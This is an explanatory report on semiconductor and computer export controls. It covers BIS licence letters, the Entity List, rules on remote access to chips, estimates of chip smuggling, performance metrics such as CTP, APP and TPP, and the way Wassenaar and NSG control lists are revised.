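The Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a manufacturer by letter that it needs a licence to send a particular processor to China, even if neither the place of use nor the buyer's identity would trigger that requirement. The requirement applies as soon as the letter arrives, and the Bureau doesn't have to show that the manufacturer knew anything about the buyer's plans. A competitor with an equivalent product can continue to ship until it gets its own letter.

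### Supercomputers and the H20 letter

In August 2022, before it had a general rule for AI chips, the US government sent letters telling Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to send their most advanced chips to China. The general rule followed on 7 October, with performance thresholds and the end-use control on supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised that rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), where it explained that it wanted to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance without unduly interfering with commercial trade.

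The 2023 revision also covered chips slightly below the thresholds. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that exporters had to notify the Bureau before shipping some of these "gray zone" chips, and the Bureau could then restrict them. Notification lets officials object to a sale without requiring a full application for every one.

On 9 April 2025 the US government wrote to Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay below the thresholds. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The end-use rule would have required a licence only for customers Nvidia knew to be building a supercomputer, whereas the letter required one for every customer in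 China.

Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. The US also used letters in May 2025 to restrict sales of chip-design software to China, and lifted those restrictions about six weeks later as part of a trade deal. Officials can impose a requirement by letter within days, before a company ships a new product in bulk, but they can drop it just as quickly in a negotiation. Since the government doesn't normally publish the letters, other countries can't easily copy the requirement.

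### Training models for weapons or military intelligence

The Bureau's guidance of 13 May 2025 dealt with what a customer trains on the chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), an exporter should treat it as a red flag if a data centre company anywhere will use advanced chips to train models for a firm headquartered in China, because the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A foreign company that trains a model that could support such uses may be added to the Entity List.

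Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations* (2025) explains that the guidance covers suppliers that know, or have reason to know, about the training. This is easy to apply if a missile institute commissions a model to design missiles. But most large models are general, so the exporter would have to predict the purpose of a model that doesn't exist yet. A model that can write software and summarise scientific papers could support a weapons programme even if nobody planned that during training.

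### The Entity List and its subsidiaries

The Bureau created the Entity List in 1997. By September 2025 the list included about 3,400 parties, about 1,100 of them Chinese, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. Exporters can easily check a list of names, but officials have to identify a buyer before they can add it to the list.

Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, shows how long this can take. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), critics faulted the commerce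 secretary in November 2026 for his department's decision not to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Investigators may want to gather evidence before they alert a suspect, but other suppliers can keep selling to it in the meantime.

A listed company can also order through a subsidiary with a different name. A rule published on 30 September 2025, usually called the Affiliates Rule, was meant to stop this by extending the restrictions to foreign firms at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the Bureau adds ownership stakes together, so the rule covers a firm if one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 20 per cent. The rule also extends down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of firm A, and A owns half of firm B, the rule covers B, although the listed company's indirect share is only a quarter.

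Because the rule depends on ownership rather than control, a listed company could reduce its stake to 49 per cent, still appoint most of the board, and avoid automatic coverage. A trade lawyer quoted by Reuters expected listed companies to restructure and the "game of whack-a-mole" to continue.

The rule had been in force for about six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes a further two-month suspension that matches the trade truce between the United States and China. Under the truce, China suspended its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports in return. In December 2026, a subsidiary not named on the Entity List is therefore still outside the list's restrictions, unless the Bureau has restricted it in some other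 way.

### Whether renting a chip counts as exporting it

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing power from a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia. The company receives only the results. The Bureau used to advise that its regulations didn't cover this. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that "physical export controls" don't reach remote access, and he introduced a bill to extend the controls to it, which the House passed.

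Those who want to treat renting like exporting point out that a company can train the same model on 10,000 rented chips as on 10,000 of its own. Many Chinese companies rent chips. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access to chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

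There is also an argument for allowing rentals. The data centre's owner can cut off a customer, which a seller can't do after the chips have reached China, and a Chinese company that can't rent American chips has more reason to buy Huawei's. This argument is strongest if the owner knows who the customer is and is willing to lose the business.

The Bureau's November 2026 rule treats a rental as an end use of the hardware, without declaring it an export. The chip supplier therefore needs a licence if the data centre's rentals exceed the 12 million TPP threshold described earlier. Unlike under the May 2025 guidance, the supplier doesn't have to consider whether a model might have a military purpose. The Bureau exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, if someone files a report about it.

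The Bureau also claims that an older rule already covered some rentals. That rule required a licence for chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, the Bureau now says the phrase always included a remote customer that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

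If a Malaysian data centre bought 10,000 H100s to rent 6,000 of them to a Chinese company, its supplier needed a licence even before November 2026, on the Bureau's reading. If it planned to rent the company only 4,000, the older rule didn't apply, but the new one does, because 4,000 H100s total about 63 million TPP.

Chips that are already installed raise the hardest legal question, because nobody ships anything when a data centre signs up a new tenant. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told bona fide operators that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". Under the November rule, data centres that already provide more than the threshold to restricted companies must get a licence by about 17 February 2027 to continue. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says it is unclear what happens to those that apply but have no licence by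 then. Lawler's bill would give the Bureau a firmer legal basis than its own interpretation of the word "for".

### What an exporter can find out

Exporters object that they can't see how a customer uses a general-purpose chip. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a data centre, which rents it to a company that serves its own customers. By then the designer may not know which country the chip is in.

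The Wassenaar Arrangement publishes questions that help exporters recognise suspicious orders, such as whether the product seems too powerful for the stated use, whether the customer is reluctant to discuss that use, and whether the supposed end user is a freight forwarder. An order for 1,000 H100s from a textile mill would raise suspicion at once, but a new data centre company has a good reason to place the same order and can answer every question truthfully before it has any tenants.

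A broad test of knowledge can also deter lawful sales. Under US export rules, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from an exporter's deliberate failure to ask. An honest data centre may be unable to give its supplier the information that the November 2026 rule requires, because its contracts forbid it to name customers. The supplier must then give up the sale or apply for a licence, which the Bureau will review case by case using factors it has not published.

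The Affiliates Rule would be harsher if it returns. According to Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026), an exporter that didn't know who owned its customer would still break the rule, though its ignorance might reduce the penalty. Large companies can pay for ownership databases, but a small one may stop selling to unfamiliar buyers. There are no good figures on how much lawful trade is lost this way.

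But controls that ignore use also draw complaints. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), chip companies objected that the AI Diffusion Rule restricted mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". Governments can take account of use and cluster size only if someone finds out what they are.

Cloud companies are in the best position to do that. They know who pays for the chips, how many each customer rents and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a provider could often recognise large training runs from such information without reading the customer's data. A training run typically uses thousands of chips together for weeks, whereas demand for a chatbot rises and falls with the time of day. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify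 the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. The conditions on H200 sales to China also require buyers to check their remote users.

Customers can get around such checks by splitting their work among providers. The November 2026 rule adds up the computing power of data centres that operate as a single pool, but not of unconnected ones. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and stay below 12 million TPP at each. Over 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the 7,000 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Training across separate sites would lose some efficiency, and the company might prefer to conceal its identity with a shell company and rent all the chips in one place.

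### How many chips smugglers have moved

Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there is little direct evidence. If 140,000 chips were smuggled and all were H100s, they could together perform about 4.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, but they were probably divided among many buyers.

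Criminal cases provide firmer evidence of a smaller number. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which is about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Its members had relabelled chips with the name of a fictitious company. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. Singapore and Malaysia have since investigated whether other servers or chips went on from Malaysia to undeclared destinations. These cases give a minimum, because they include only the schemes that prosecutors discovered.

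It is harder to work out which Chinese models were trained using smuggled chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from sale to China. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad instead of smuggling them.

Most of the chips in the known smuggling cases were already on the US control list, and sending them to China required a licence. The smugglers got them by giving a false destination. Before November 2026, a seller generally needed no licence to ship the same chips to Singapore or Malaysia unless it knew they would go to a forbidden destination or a restricted buyer. A smuggler therefore only had to convince the seller, who wanted to make the sale.

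The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Officials now review these orders themselves, so they can check a suspicious buyer against intelligence that a seller doesn't have. But a Singaporean bank that wants eight H100s for its own fraud detection generally has to wait for a licence too.

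## How thresholds for computers and chips have been rewritten

Governments usually set a speed threshold to decide which chips are advanced enough to need an export license. Ordinary products reach the threshold within a few years, and officials then have to raise it or measure something else. They have done both several times since the 1990s, first for supercomputers and then for AI chips.

### Millions of theoretical operations

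In the 1990s officials rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Intel's 386 processor of 1985 rates about 6 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The US limit for national security controls was 260 MTOPS until 1998, when it rose to 2,000.

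The calculation had three steps:

1. Find the effective calculating rate R of each arithmetic unit, in millions of operations per second.
2. Multiply R by a length adjustment L = 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the number of bits in each operand. The result is the unit's theoretical performance, TP.
3. Add up the units, fastest first: CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ. The coefficient C is 0.75 for units that share memory. For units with separate memories it falls from 0.75 to 0.30 as their number grows, and further if their links are slow.

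Four processors rated at 1,000 MTOPS each that share memory score 3,250. Three hundred such processors with separate memories and fast links score about 143,000, less than half the sum of their individual ratings.

CTP stopped being a reliable measure when makers of cheap processors added instructions for video and sound, which perform several short calculations at once. CTP weights each operation by L, which is 1 for a 64-bit operation and 2/3 for a 32-bit one. A processor that can perform either two 64-bit or four 32-bit operations per cycle scores 2.67 per cycle instead of 2, because officials used the highest result. The Bureau estimated that counting short operations overstated such machines' performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to count as a supercomputer under US export rules, and Apple ran a television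 advertisement that showed tanks surrounding it.

CTP also failed to distinguish vector supercomputers from clusters of ordinary processors, which anyone could assemble. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which suits some weapons simulations and other scientific work. US officials considered vector supercomputers more important for national security and easier to control than clusters, but CTP arguably understated the vector machines' performance.

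Since 1999, people had suggested simply counting processors, or including the speed of memory or of the links between processors. The Bureau rejected these ideas because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 Wassenaar members agreed to replace CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), and the United States adopted it on 24 April 2006. The formula is

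APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Here R is the peak number of additions and multiplications, in trillions per second, that a processor can perform at 64 bits or longer; shorter operations do not count. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

For example, a computer might have 100 ordinary processors that each perform four 64-bit operations per cycle at 3 billion cycles per second. Each processor has an R of 0.012, so the computer's APP is 0.3 × 0.012 × 100 = 0.36 WT, which was below the first limit of 0.75 WT. With vector processors of the same speed, the computer would have reached 1.08 WT and needed a licence.

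The Bureau chose a threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT) partly because Chinese organisations had already built clusters of ordinary processors that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. The rules exclude processors connected only by a local network, so a customer could still buy many unlisted servers and link them.

### Eight limits in sixteen years

Members have raised the limit seven times since then. The last column of the table shows the limit divided by 0.3, which is the peak speed of a computer exactly at the limit with no vector processors.

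| Agreed in December | Limit | Peak speed without vector processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.75 WT | 2.5 teraflops |
| 2009 | 1.5 WT | 5 teraflops |
| 2011 | 3 WT | 10 teraflops |
| 2013 | 8 WT | 27 teraflops |
| 2015 | 12.5 WT | 42 teraflops |
| 2016 | 16 WT | 53 teraflops |
| 2017 (probably) | 29 WT | 97 teraflops |
| 2021 | 70 WT | 233 teraflops |

The American implementing rules show that members mostly adjusted the limit to keep up with commercial processors. They doubled it in 2011 because two leading manufacturers had announced eight-core processors, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). The same rule clarified that officials must add up all processors and accelerators that work simultaneously on one piece of silicon. The Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016)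 records the increase to 12.5 WT, and the trade journal WorldECR (2017) reported the next one, to 16 WT.

In 2021 large commercial servers with 32 processors were approaching 29 WT, and banks, hospitals and genetics laboratories wanted more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that members expected the new limit of 70 WT to leave room for "a few years' growth". The Bureau predicted no change in the number of licence applications, since the limit only kept pace with the technology. None of these explanations includes a new estimate of how much computing power a weapons designer needs.

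From 0.75 WT in 2005 to 70 WT in 2021, the limit rose 93-fold, or about 33 per cent a year. Computers improved faster.

| | 2005 | 2021 | Average yearly rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar limit | 0.75 WT | 70 WT | 33% |
| AMD server processor, 64-bit peak | 0.0096 teraflops (Opteron 280) | 2.5 teraflops (EPYC 7763) | 42% |
| 500th-fastest supercomputer, measured speed | 1.65 teraflops | 1,650 teraflops | 54% |
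| Fastest supercomputer, measured speed | 281 teraflops | 442,000 teraflops | 58% |

Although members repeatedly raised the limit, the control covered a growing share of powerful computers. It would have taken about 260 of the 2005 processors to reach that year's limit, but only 93 of the 2021 processors to reach the 2021 limit. A computer at the 2005 limit was roughly as fast as that year's 500th-fastest supercomputer, while one at the 2021 limit was about a seventh as fast as the 500th-fastest in 2021.

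A separate limit, on the software and know-how for developing or producing computers, rose faster, from 0.04 WT in 2005 to 24 WT in 2022, or about 46 per cent a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains the last increase. Companies could already join eight processors without special expertise, and experts expected a single processor to reach 2.5 WT by 2025. Eight of those make 20 WT, so without the increase members would have been controlling know-how that nobody needed. Members also removed this software and know-how from the Sensitive List.

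New limits take time to become law. A 1997 US law requires the president to send Congress a report 60 days before raising the limit for many countries. The December 2009 increase took effect in the United States in June 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011). The December 2021 increase took effect in March 2023.

### Why 64-bit arithmetic says little about AI chips

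Weather models and simulations of nuclear explosions need 64-bit precision because small rounding errors can build up. Neural networks tolerate much rougher arithmetic, and developers now train them mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit operations, which Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) does not count.

Nvidia's H100 performs up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Because it counts as a non-vector processor, it rates about 20 weighted teraflops (WT), so a server with eight of them far exceeds the 70 WT limit. The B300 of 2025 performs more than twice as many 16-bit operations as the H100 but only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit ones. Eight B300s rate about 3 WT, which was the limit in 2011.

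In its general rule for AI chips of October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore used a different measure, which it later named total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers usually count both in the speeds on their data sheets, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. The highest result across bit lengths applies.

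The three metrics give short operations very different weights. The table shows how much one operation counts compared with a 64-bit operation.

| Bit length | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

Doubling a chip's speed by halving the length of the numbers therefore raised its CTP but doesn't change its TPP.

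Nvidia's specifications list the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit figure of 1,979 trillion, multiplied by 8, gives the same result. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, but these don't count toward TPP. The H20, which Nvidia later made for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368.

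### From link speed to performance density

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Both figures closely match Nvidia's A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Officials included the link speed because a large training run depends on many chips working together.

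Nvidia slowed the links between chips without changing the processors. Within about a month it offered the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. A spokesperson said the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The H800, a version of the H100 with similarly slowed links, followed in 2023.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed | Memory bandwidth | Performance density |
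|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2,039 GB/s | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2,039 GB/s | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 19.4 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 2.9 |

The slower links were a mild handicap. In the earlier example of a training run, connections between groups of chips needed to carry at most 170 gigabits per second per chip, well below the slower links' 3,200 gigabits (400 gigabytes) per second. Traffic within a group is heavier, so engineers had to work around the limit there. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

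In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. But if TPP had been the only limit, Nvidia could have avoided it by dividing the H100 into smaller chips. A chip with a quarter of the H100's circuits would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the limit of 4,800, and four of them would do the work of one H100. The Bureau therefore added a limit on performance density, or TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4. The smaller chip would have the same density, because both its TPP and its area would be a quarter of the H100's.

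The 2023 rule for data-centre chips had several bands:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to the Bureau before shipment |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to the Bureau before shipment |

The density threshold of 5.92 is just below the A100's density. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs at least 811 square millimetres of silicon to stay below that threshold, and the machines that print chips can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time. A designer can no longer avoid the licence requirement by making a modern chip somewhat smaller. The chip would have to be about a tenth of the size of an H100 to bring its TPP below 1,600, and the buyer would then need ten times as many.

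The density limit also makes the controls expensive to avoid. Nvidia could sell the H20, a large chip with most of its computing circuits disabled, but it still had to pay for all the silicon. A buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100.

### The H20 and what TPP leaves out

The H20 falls outside the bands because its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 band and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which the lowest band starts. Nvidia could therefore sell it without a licence or advance notice. The company similarly reduced the TPP of a gaming card for China, from about 5,300 in the RTX 4090 to about 4,700 in the RTX 4090 D.

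Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2023 that the company was working with the US government on products that complied with the new rules. That month, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies against redesigning a chip to fall just below the threshold. If the new chip could still be used for AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

The H20 is slow at training but good at running finished models. To produce each token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and for a single user this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read it in 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 in 20.9, so the H20 can produce up to 57 tokens per second and the H100 up to 48. When a chip serves many users at once, the arithmetic matters more, and the H100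 is much faster.

TPP does not reflect memory speed. The government addressed this in April 2025 with the letter described earlier, which covered chips with the H20's memory or link bandwidth. By then Nvidia had been selling the H20 for about a year. The following month, Huang said Nvidia could not further modify the Hopper design, on which the H20 is based. The H200 rule of January 2026 also limits memory bandwidth. Officials have thus returned to two measurements, memory speed and link speed, that the Bureau rejected in 2006.

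Other governments also have to update their figures. The British Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025) announced new parameters for a national control on the chips most suitable for training AI. It also summarises the latest changes to Wassenaar's lists, none of which changes the limit for computers.

### Three ways to keep a chip limit current

Suppose a government adopts a limit of 4,800 TPP in October 2022, when the H100 is just coming onto the market, and wants the limit to still be useful three years later. It could review the number on a schedule, tie it to the fastest chip available, or base it on something a buyer could do with the chips.

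Regulators can review thresholds on a schedule. Raimondo said in 2023 that she expected to update the chip rules at least once a year. Reviewers can consider evidence that no formula includes, and they can change the metric as well as the number, as the Bureau did when it replaced link speed. They can also leave the number unchanged. The main American threshold was still 4,800 in October 2025, although the fastest chips were many times faster than the A100.

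Between reviews, companies can sell products designed to fall just below the threshold. The A800 and H800 were available for most of the first year and the H20 for about another year, so chips designed around the rule then in force were on sale for roughly two of the three years. These periods would be longer in a group like Wassenaar, whose members sometimes need more than a year to put a decision into law.

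Reviewers can also forget to update a number. A US rule on processing licence applications contained an exception for computers of up to 500 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2006 that it had repeatedly overlooked this figure when it raised the main limit. It would be safer to write each threshold in one place and have every other rule refer to it.

In October 2022 the limit of 4,800 was about 30 per cent of the H100's TPP. The government could write that percentage into the rule, so that the limit rises automatically whenever a faster chip comes out. Nobody would have to negotiate each increase, and companies could predict which products would soon be free to export.

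By October 2025 Nvidia was selling the B300, whose fastest version performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Multiplying by the 4-bit length gives a TPP of about 60,000, and a limit set at 30 per cent of that would be about 18,200. The H100 and H200, at 15,800, would no longer need a licence, although they can train the same models as before. Part of the increase in TPP comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for running models. If only 16-bit operations counted, the B300's TPP would be about 40,000 and the limit about 12,100, which would keep the H100 under control but release the A100 and A800.

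Indexing also lets the leading manufacturer raise its own export limit by releasing a faster product. This approach makes sense for keeping a rival a fixed distance behind, but it moves the limit in the wrong direction if the aim is to deny someone a dangerous ability.

The government could instead define the limit by capability, starting from a model it considers dangerous. Suppose training that model in 2022 takes 10^26 FLOP. As calculated earlier, 107,000 chips of 4,800 TPP could do this in 90 days. The government would then set the limit for a single chip low enough that a cluster of 107,000 chips could not train the model in 90 days.

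The limit has to fall as training becomes more efficient. At the 3-fold yearly rate used earlier, it would drop by a factor of 27 in three years, to about 180 TPP, which is below the 330 or so of Sony's PlayStation 5, a games console from 2020. Even at 1.8-fold a year, the limit would be about 820 after three years, and a mid-range gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4060 has a TPP of about 970. No licensing office could deal with every sale of such products, and millions of people already own them. Exporters would also have to follow a limit based on disputed estimates of software progress, which they can't find on a data sheet.

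| Method | Limit in October 2025 | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review, as the US practised it | 4,800 TPP | Companies sell chips designed to fit below the line until officials react |
| 30 per cent of the fastest chip | 18,200 TPP | The H100 and H200 no longer need a licence |
| Fixed training capability | 180 TPP | Games consoles need a licence |

Scheduled review is the most practical of the three because its weakness is delay, which officials can shorten. They could require companies to give notice before selling any new data-centre chip within, say, 20 per cent of a threshold, and use letters to restrict products released between reviews. At each review, they could calculate both the indexed figure and the capability figure. In this example, they would have learned from those figures that an H100 was no longer close to the fastest chip on sale, but that a cluster of H100s could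 train far more capable models than in 2022.

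## Who changes the lists, and what happens without consensus

The United States did not need another government's consent to rewrite its chip thresholds in October 2023. In a group of supplier states, every member must agree to a new threshold, and each must then put it into law.

### From a proposal to a published list

To change a list, a member government drafts new wording and sends it to the other members with its technical reasons. Its licensing officials may have noticed that they approve every application for some product, or its intelligence agencies may have found a weapons programme buying something unlisted. Experts from the member governments discuss the draft. The plenary, a meeting of all members usually held once a year, adopts it if nobody objects.

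| Regime | Who examines the draft | Who adopts it | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Technical Experts Meeting | Plenary | New edition of the Annex |
| NSG | Technical Experts Group, if the Consultative Group asks it to | Plenary | The group's website each year; an IAEA circular every three years |
| Wassenaar | Experts Group | Plenary, usually in December | New edition of the lists |

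Wassenaar members normally submit proposals early in the year, so the Experts Group can discuss them over several meetings before December. If the experts can't agree, the sponsor can resubmit the proposal the next year. According to NTI's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a separate General Working Group handles policy, so a proposal to change the reporting duties would presumably go there.

Members keep these discussions confidential. The NSG argues in the IAEA circular of May 2026 that confidentiality allows frank discussion and makes consensus easier. Outsiders see the new wording but rarely learn which proposals failed or who opposed them.

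Each regime also works mostly on its own. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2019) drew on interviews and briefings with 12 current and former delegates and officials. Brockmann found that the regimes discussed emerging technologies separately, even when the same technology mattered to several of them, and that official talks between regimes needed the consent of all their members. This would be awkward for AI chips, which can help simulate nuclear explosions, missile flight and conventional weapons.

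### Nearly a year to stop controlling underwater cameras

In December 2025 the Wassenaar Arrangement removed its entries for underwater vision and lighting systems because members no longer saw any military significance in the equipment. European exporters still needed licences for it until the following November.

The table shows how the removal passed into EU law. The European Studies Unit's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) gives the date of the new lists, and the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) gives the dates of the drafts.

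| Date | Step | Days since the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Wassenaar plenary ends | 0 |
| 5 December 2025 | Wassenaar publishes the new lists | 1 |
| 26 January 2026 | Austria's parliament receives a draft EU update | 53 |
| 17 April 2026 | It receives a revised draft | 134 |
| September 2026 | The Commission announces the update | About 280 |
| 19 November 2026 | The EU publishes it | 350 |
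| 20 November 2026 | The licence requirement ends | 351 |

The two-month period for objections explains only part of the delay. The revised draft is dated 16 April, one day after the member states told the Commission that they had accepted new commitments on chips and other items. The EU puts all the year's changes into one regulation, so the change on underwater cameras may have had to wait for an unrelated agreement.

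The six earlier list updates, adopted from 2021 to 2025, each took between nine and thirteen weeks to go from adoption to publication, according to the dates in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

When members remove an item, delay costs companies money because the companies have to keep applying for licences that the members no longer think necessary. When members add an item, a buyer who reads the new list in December can try to order the item before the licence requirement starts.

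The gap can be longer in the NSG. Reitmann explains that each government chooses whether to act on the yearly changes or wait for the consolidated edition that the IAEA publishes every three years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (2023) announced changes that members had agreed in July 2023. The EU included that year's changes in its November 2024 update, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The IAEA edition came out on 21 April 2026, 33 months after the decision. A government that waited for it would have applied the old text for more than 17 months after the EU replaced it.

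### Small corrections and one long review

Most changes to the lists are small. Between the 1994 and 2024 editions of the MTCR Annex, members extended the entries for liquid-fuelled engines to cover gelled-propellant motors, and in 2019 they adjusted the accuracy figures for guidance equipment. Neither change would move a Scud or a Reaper drone into a different category.

Even small changes to the MTCR Annex may have stopped for a while. The EU's 2025 update still relied on the March 2024 Annex. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the 2026 update reflects decisions made in 2025 by Wassenaar, the NSG and the Australia Group, but the article doesn't mention the MTCR.

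Reitmann reports one list change from the NSG's 2025 plenary, to the entry on turboexpanders, which are machines that cool a gas by letting it expand. Members lowered the outlet temperatures in the entry to match how the machines operate and added helium to the gases it covers.

Yearly corrections like these can leave older entries unexamined, so NSG members began a fundamental review of both lists at their 2010 plenary in Christchurch. Technical experts met regularly for three years, and members completed the review at the 2013 plenary in Prague with 54 agreed amendments. That total is a poor measure of how much the lists changed, because the NSG counts clarifications and corrections as amendments, along with additions and deletions.

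The Prague plenary also created the standing Technical Experts Group. The Consultative Group can ask it whether to add or delete an entry, whether a figure is out of date, or whether the lists take account of a new technology. The experts meet only when they have been asked such a question. The NSG has no secretariat, so Japan distributes the documents, the United States runs the information system and Germany hosts the website.

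### The intrusion software entry

A badly drafted entry can take longer to fix than an outdated number. The encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes how members added internet surveillance systems and "intrusion software" to their list in December 2013. Activists and researchers had found European spyware being used against dissidents in countries such as Bahrain.

The definition required intrusion software to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or modify data, or change a program's normal path so that the program would carry out instructions from outside.

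Members controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't control intrusion software itself. Controlling it would have made every traveller with an infected phone an exporter.

Security researchers objected that the definition also covered their ordinary work. Suppose a researcher in Germany finds a flaw in a South Korean company's phones. To prove the flaw is serious, she writes an exploit, a short program that bypasses the phone's protections and makes it run her instructions. The exploit meets the definition, so her explanation of how it works is arguably technology for developing intrusion software. She might need a licence to send the explanation privately to the manufacturer, but not to publish it where anyone, including criminals, could read it, because the lists exempt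 information in the public domain.

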